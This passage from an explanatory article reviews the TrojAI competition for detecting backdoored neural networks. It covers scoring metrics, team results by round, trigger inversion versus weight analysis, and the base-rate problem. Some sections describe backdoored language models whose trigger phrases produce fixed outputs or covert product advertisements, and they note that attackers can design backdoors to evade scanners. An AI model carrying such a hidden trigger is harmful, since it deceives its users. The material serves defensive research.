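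Unlike a buyer, the teams could practise on models made in the same way as the hidden ones, which made their task easier. The evaluators reduced this help over time, and in some later rounds they published only one clean and one backdoored model.

### The cost of a confident mistake

The leaderboard that NIST published showed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, along with its ROC-AUC and running time. For a model that receives the score p, the cross-entropy loss is

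$$\ell(p, y) = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

where y is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. A scanner that gives a clean model a score of 0.999 incurs a loss of −ln(0.001), or 6.9, three times the loss for a score of 0.9. Answering 0.5 for every model gives an average loss of 0.693. TrojAI (2020), in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, gave the pass mark for the first round as a loss below 0.3465, half of what a team would get by always answering 0.5.

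Suppose a scanner judges 95 of 100 models correctly and five wrongly, always with 99.9% confidence. Its average loss is 0.346, so it only just passes, and a sixth mistake would raise the loss to 0.415. If it gave the same verdicts with 95% confidence, its loss would be 0.199. The ROC-AUC would be the same in both cases because it depends only on how the scores rank the models.

Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC can favour different scanners. In a round on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, one team submitted a scanner that returned only two scores, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. A scanner would get these figures if it caught all of 60 backdoored models and wrongly flagged five of 60 clean ones. Another submission from the same team used a wider range of scores. It had the highest ROC-AUC of the round, 0.992, but a higher cross-entropy,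 0.244.

Small test sets also make the scores imprecise. On the first round's holdout set, the team IceTorch had a cross-entropy of 0.225, for which TrojAI gave a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.1.

### Scores by round

The next table summarises the ROC-AUCs that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for teams from Purdue University, the research institute SRI and Indiana University Bloomington. Purdue's team developed several scanners, including K-Arm, PICCOLO and ODSCAN, and SRI worked on TopoTrigger. Rows that cover several rounds give the range.

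| Task | Date | Test models per round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (4 rounds) | 2020–21 | 100–288 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Text analysis (5 rounds) | 2021–22 | 360–504 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.85 |
| Object detection | Aug 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification | Sep 2022 | 216 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection | Feb 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | – | – |
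| Agents in a simple game (2 rounds) | Jul–Aug 2023 | 238–296 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android malware | Nov 2023 | 120 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | Feb 2024 | 48 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models | Apr 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are high, but they come from 17 of the 25 detection rounds. Reese and colleagues describe these as rounds where trigger inversion achieved acceptable results, so the list probably leaves out some of the method's failures. A few of SRI's entries did not search for a trigger. For the game-playing agents, SRI measured how strongly each part of the agent's view affected its choice of action. For the language models, it looked for word sequences that the model had memorised unusually well.

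Purdue's results are the most consistent, with ROC-AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 in every round before the last. But they came from skilled researchers who built new scanners for images, text, object detectors and language models, so a buyer with a single tool should expect lower scores.

Some entries ranked the models fairly well but gave poor probabilities. Indiana's entry for August 2020 had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the loss from always answering 0.5. It must have assigned probabilities close to 0 or 1 to many models it got wrong. SRI's entry for network traffic had a cross-entropy of 0.65, barely better than always answering 0.5.

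### A perfect score on language models

In the April 2024 round, which was small and unusually easy, four teams perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones, but Reese and colleagues call today's largest models "an unsolved security challenge".

The round had only 12 test models. If six were clean and six backdoored, random scores would separate them perfectly only once in 924 attempts, so luck alone does not explain the result. But a good, imperfect scanner could easily have got a perfect score. If the scores for each group follow bell curves of the same width, a scanner with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 would do so about one time in five. Purdue's scanner, BAIT, also got a perfect score at its first attempt on a revised version of the round, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

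The backdoors were also easy to find. Each one linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and the models had seen these phrases so often in training that they would reproduce them. For example, when a prompt ended with "mercury", the model would add "laboratory thermometer", which completed the trigger. The evaluators had also included only models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

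The next language-model round, in October 2024, was harder because the trigger, still a fixed phrase, altered the content of the answer instead of producing a set sentence. For example, a model might answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question. The models also wrote advertisements that had not been in their training data. No scanner reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6, and their cross-entropies were above 1.0, worse than assigning every model a probability of 0.5.

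Some scanners also did worse on weaker backdoors. The evaluators had left 12 models out of the April round because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. When they used these models to test the four scanners that had scored perfectly, the results varied widely, and the worst scanner did little better than guessing. Weak backdoors had mattered much less in an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text. Most of those triggers scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on a measure where the official round required 0.75, but the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to detect, and the April comparison is imprecise because it used only 12 models.

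### Scanners tuned to one round

Teams usually knew what kinds of trigger to expect, and many tuned their scanners to them. To see how much this mattered, the evaluators ran the scanners from TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds on the models from all three. All three rounds used image classifiers, so this was a mild test, but many scanners still did much worse outside their own round. One team's third-round scanners did well on third-round models but poorly on those from the second and fourth rounds.

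The team that included Purdue built second-round scanners that transferred poorly to the fourth round, but some of its fourth-round scanners also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third. The team seems to have developed more general methods in response to the harder rounds.

The evaluators also compared each scanner's results on the training, test and holdout sets of the fourth round. Three successive submissions from one team did very well on the training models and badly on both hidden sets, which suggests that the scanner had learned peculiarities of the training models. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the evaluators found no sign that teams were using repeated submissions to learn about the test set.

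Adapting a scanner to another kind of model takes more than retuning. Reese and colleagues report that each change of domain required substantial work, even when the general idea stayed the same. SRI's method for game-playing agents did transfer without retuning, but between two games with the same goal and much the same rules. Its ROC-AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when it moved from a game with one fixed kind of obstacle course to one with random obstacles.

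In a separate analysis, the evaluators examined which features of a model affected scanners' accuracy. The choice of a well-known architecture or dataset often made little difference. The number of passes through the training data, the batch size and the learning rate mattered more, so scanners could give different results for the same network trained on the same images by two suppliers. Scanners also tended to be less accurate on models with few classes. In the fourth round, the best scanner gave higher scores to backdoored models with two triggers than to those with one.

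### Weight analysis, the main rival

Weight analysis, trigger inversion's main competitor in TrojAI, examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It calculates statistics such as the weights' mean, their largest value and the singular values of each weight matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A classifier then compares these statistics with those of models known to be clean or backdoored.

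A simpler version feeds the weights into logistic regression. This is hard when the models began training from different random weights, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights within each layer removes the effect of that order, and on a set of handwritten-digit models from a 2022 contest it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards each weight's original position, and on one group of TrojAI image classifiers it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

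Seven of the rounds listed under trigger inversion also have results for one or both kinds of weight analysis:

| Round | Best trigger-inversion entry | Weight statistics | Logistic regression on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, Aug 2022 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classification, Sep 2022 | 0.86 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, Feb 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Game-playing agents, Jul 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
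| Game-playing agents, Aug 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Android malware, Nov 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| Network traffic, Feb 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 | – |

Neither logistic regression nor trigger inversion performs best throughout. The two did equally well in the first object-detection round, which used two architectures and one dataset. In the second round, which used more architectures and datasets, logistic regression performed close to chance.

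Weight analysis is usually much faster than trigger inversion. In the PDF round, calculating and classifying the weight statistics took 613 seconds for all the models combined. But it works less well on larger models, where the changes that create a backdoor can be spread over more weights. It also produces only a score, while trigger inversion gives the buyer a pattern to test on new inputs. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to choose which models to examine, then trigger inversion to check them. They describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for the larger models of the later rounds.

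Both approaches depend on their settings. The evaluators took a weight-analysis scanner with a ROC-AUC of 0.987 and retrained it with 128 values of one setting at a time, all within the range its designers recommended. They then ran each version on the same 119 models. Verdicts were wrong in 1% of cases when they varied the minimum number of examples in a branch of the scanner's decision trees, 10% when they varied the learning rate, and 21% when they varied the number of features considered at each split. The learning rates that led to wrong verdicts overlapped with those that led to correct ones, so the evaluators could not identify a safe range. Trigger searches can be just as sensitive, as ABS was to its size limit.

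### What makes a backdoor detectable

The Indiana team also studied why some backdoors are harder to detect than others. It compares two probability distributions over inputs and answers, one for the ordinary task and one that the backdoored model has in effect learned. The distance d between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The team shows that, when stamped inputs are more common in the backdoored model's distribution than in ordinary data,

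$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

B is the set of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger produces the target label, and Pr(B) is its share of ordinary data. β measures how much weight the backdoored model's distribution gives to stamped inputs, relative to how common the originals are. κ is how many times more common the originals are than stamped inputs in ordinary data. Δ measures how much the answers to stamped inputs differ between the two distributions, and Z keeps the total probability at one.

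If the trigger never occurs in ordinary data, the κ term is zero and the two bounds are equal. In a classifier with ten equally common classes and β = 0.1, a universal backdoor works on the nine classes other than the target, so Pr(B) = 0.9, Z = 1.09 and d = 0.083. For a backdoor with one victim class, Pr(B) = 0.1, Z = 1.01 and d = 0.0099, which is about an eighth of the value for the universal backdoor. This is consistent with the difficulty many scanners have with label-specific backdoors.

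The formula helps explain results but cannot be used to scan a model, because calculating d requires knowing the trigger. Even when the distance is large, a particular scanner may still miss the backdoor. Attackers can also build backdoors to defeat trigger searches, so passing a scan cannot prove that a model is clean.

### When backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but the share among models on the market is unknown and probably far lower. If π is the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of those that the scanner catches and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

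$$\Pr(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner detects 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, have a backdoor.

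A scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones is better than most of those in the trials. If the scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, its ROC-AUC is about 0.98. Under the same assumption, a scanner with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, the best result for object detection, would have to flag about 12% of clean models to catch 90% of backdoored ones.

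The scan is still useful. A flagged model is about 18 times as likely to have a backdoor as a model chosen at random. About one in 9,500 of the models that pass has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 among all the models scanned. But a buyer who rejected every flagged model would turn away about 55 clean models for each backdoored one.

For half of all flagged models to have a backdoor, the scanner could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of clean models. Even if it raised no false alarms in a trial, evaluators would need to test more than 3,000 clean models to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was that low. TrojAI's largest test set had 504 models. If half were clean, a scanner that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%.

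A second scanner would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and two scanners with independent errors each catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones, about 24% of the models that both flag would have a backdoor. In practice the errors are partly shared, since some clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the TrojAI teams.

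The evaluators found some benefit from combining scanners. They trained a program to merge the scores of each team's best entry, and in 10 of 11 rounds it had a lower cross-entropy than the best single entry. In the first round on film and product reviews, for example, cross-entropy fell from 0.252 to 0.134. However, the program learned how to weight the scanners from models that the evaluators already knew to be clean or trojaned, and Reese and colleagues report that combined scanners did not always keep their advantage on holdout models.
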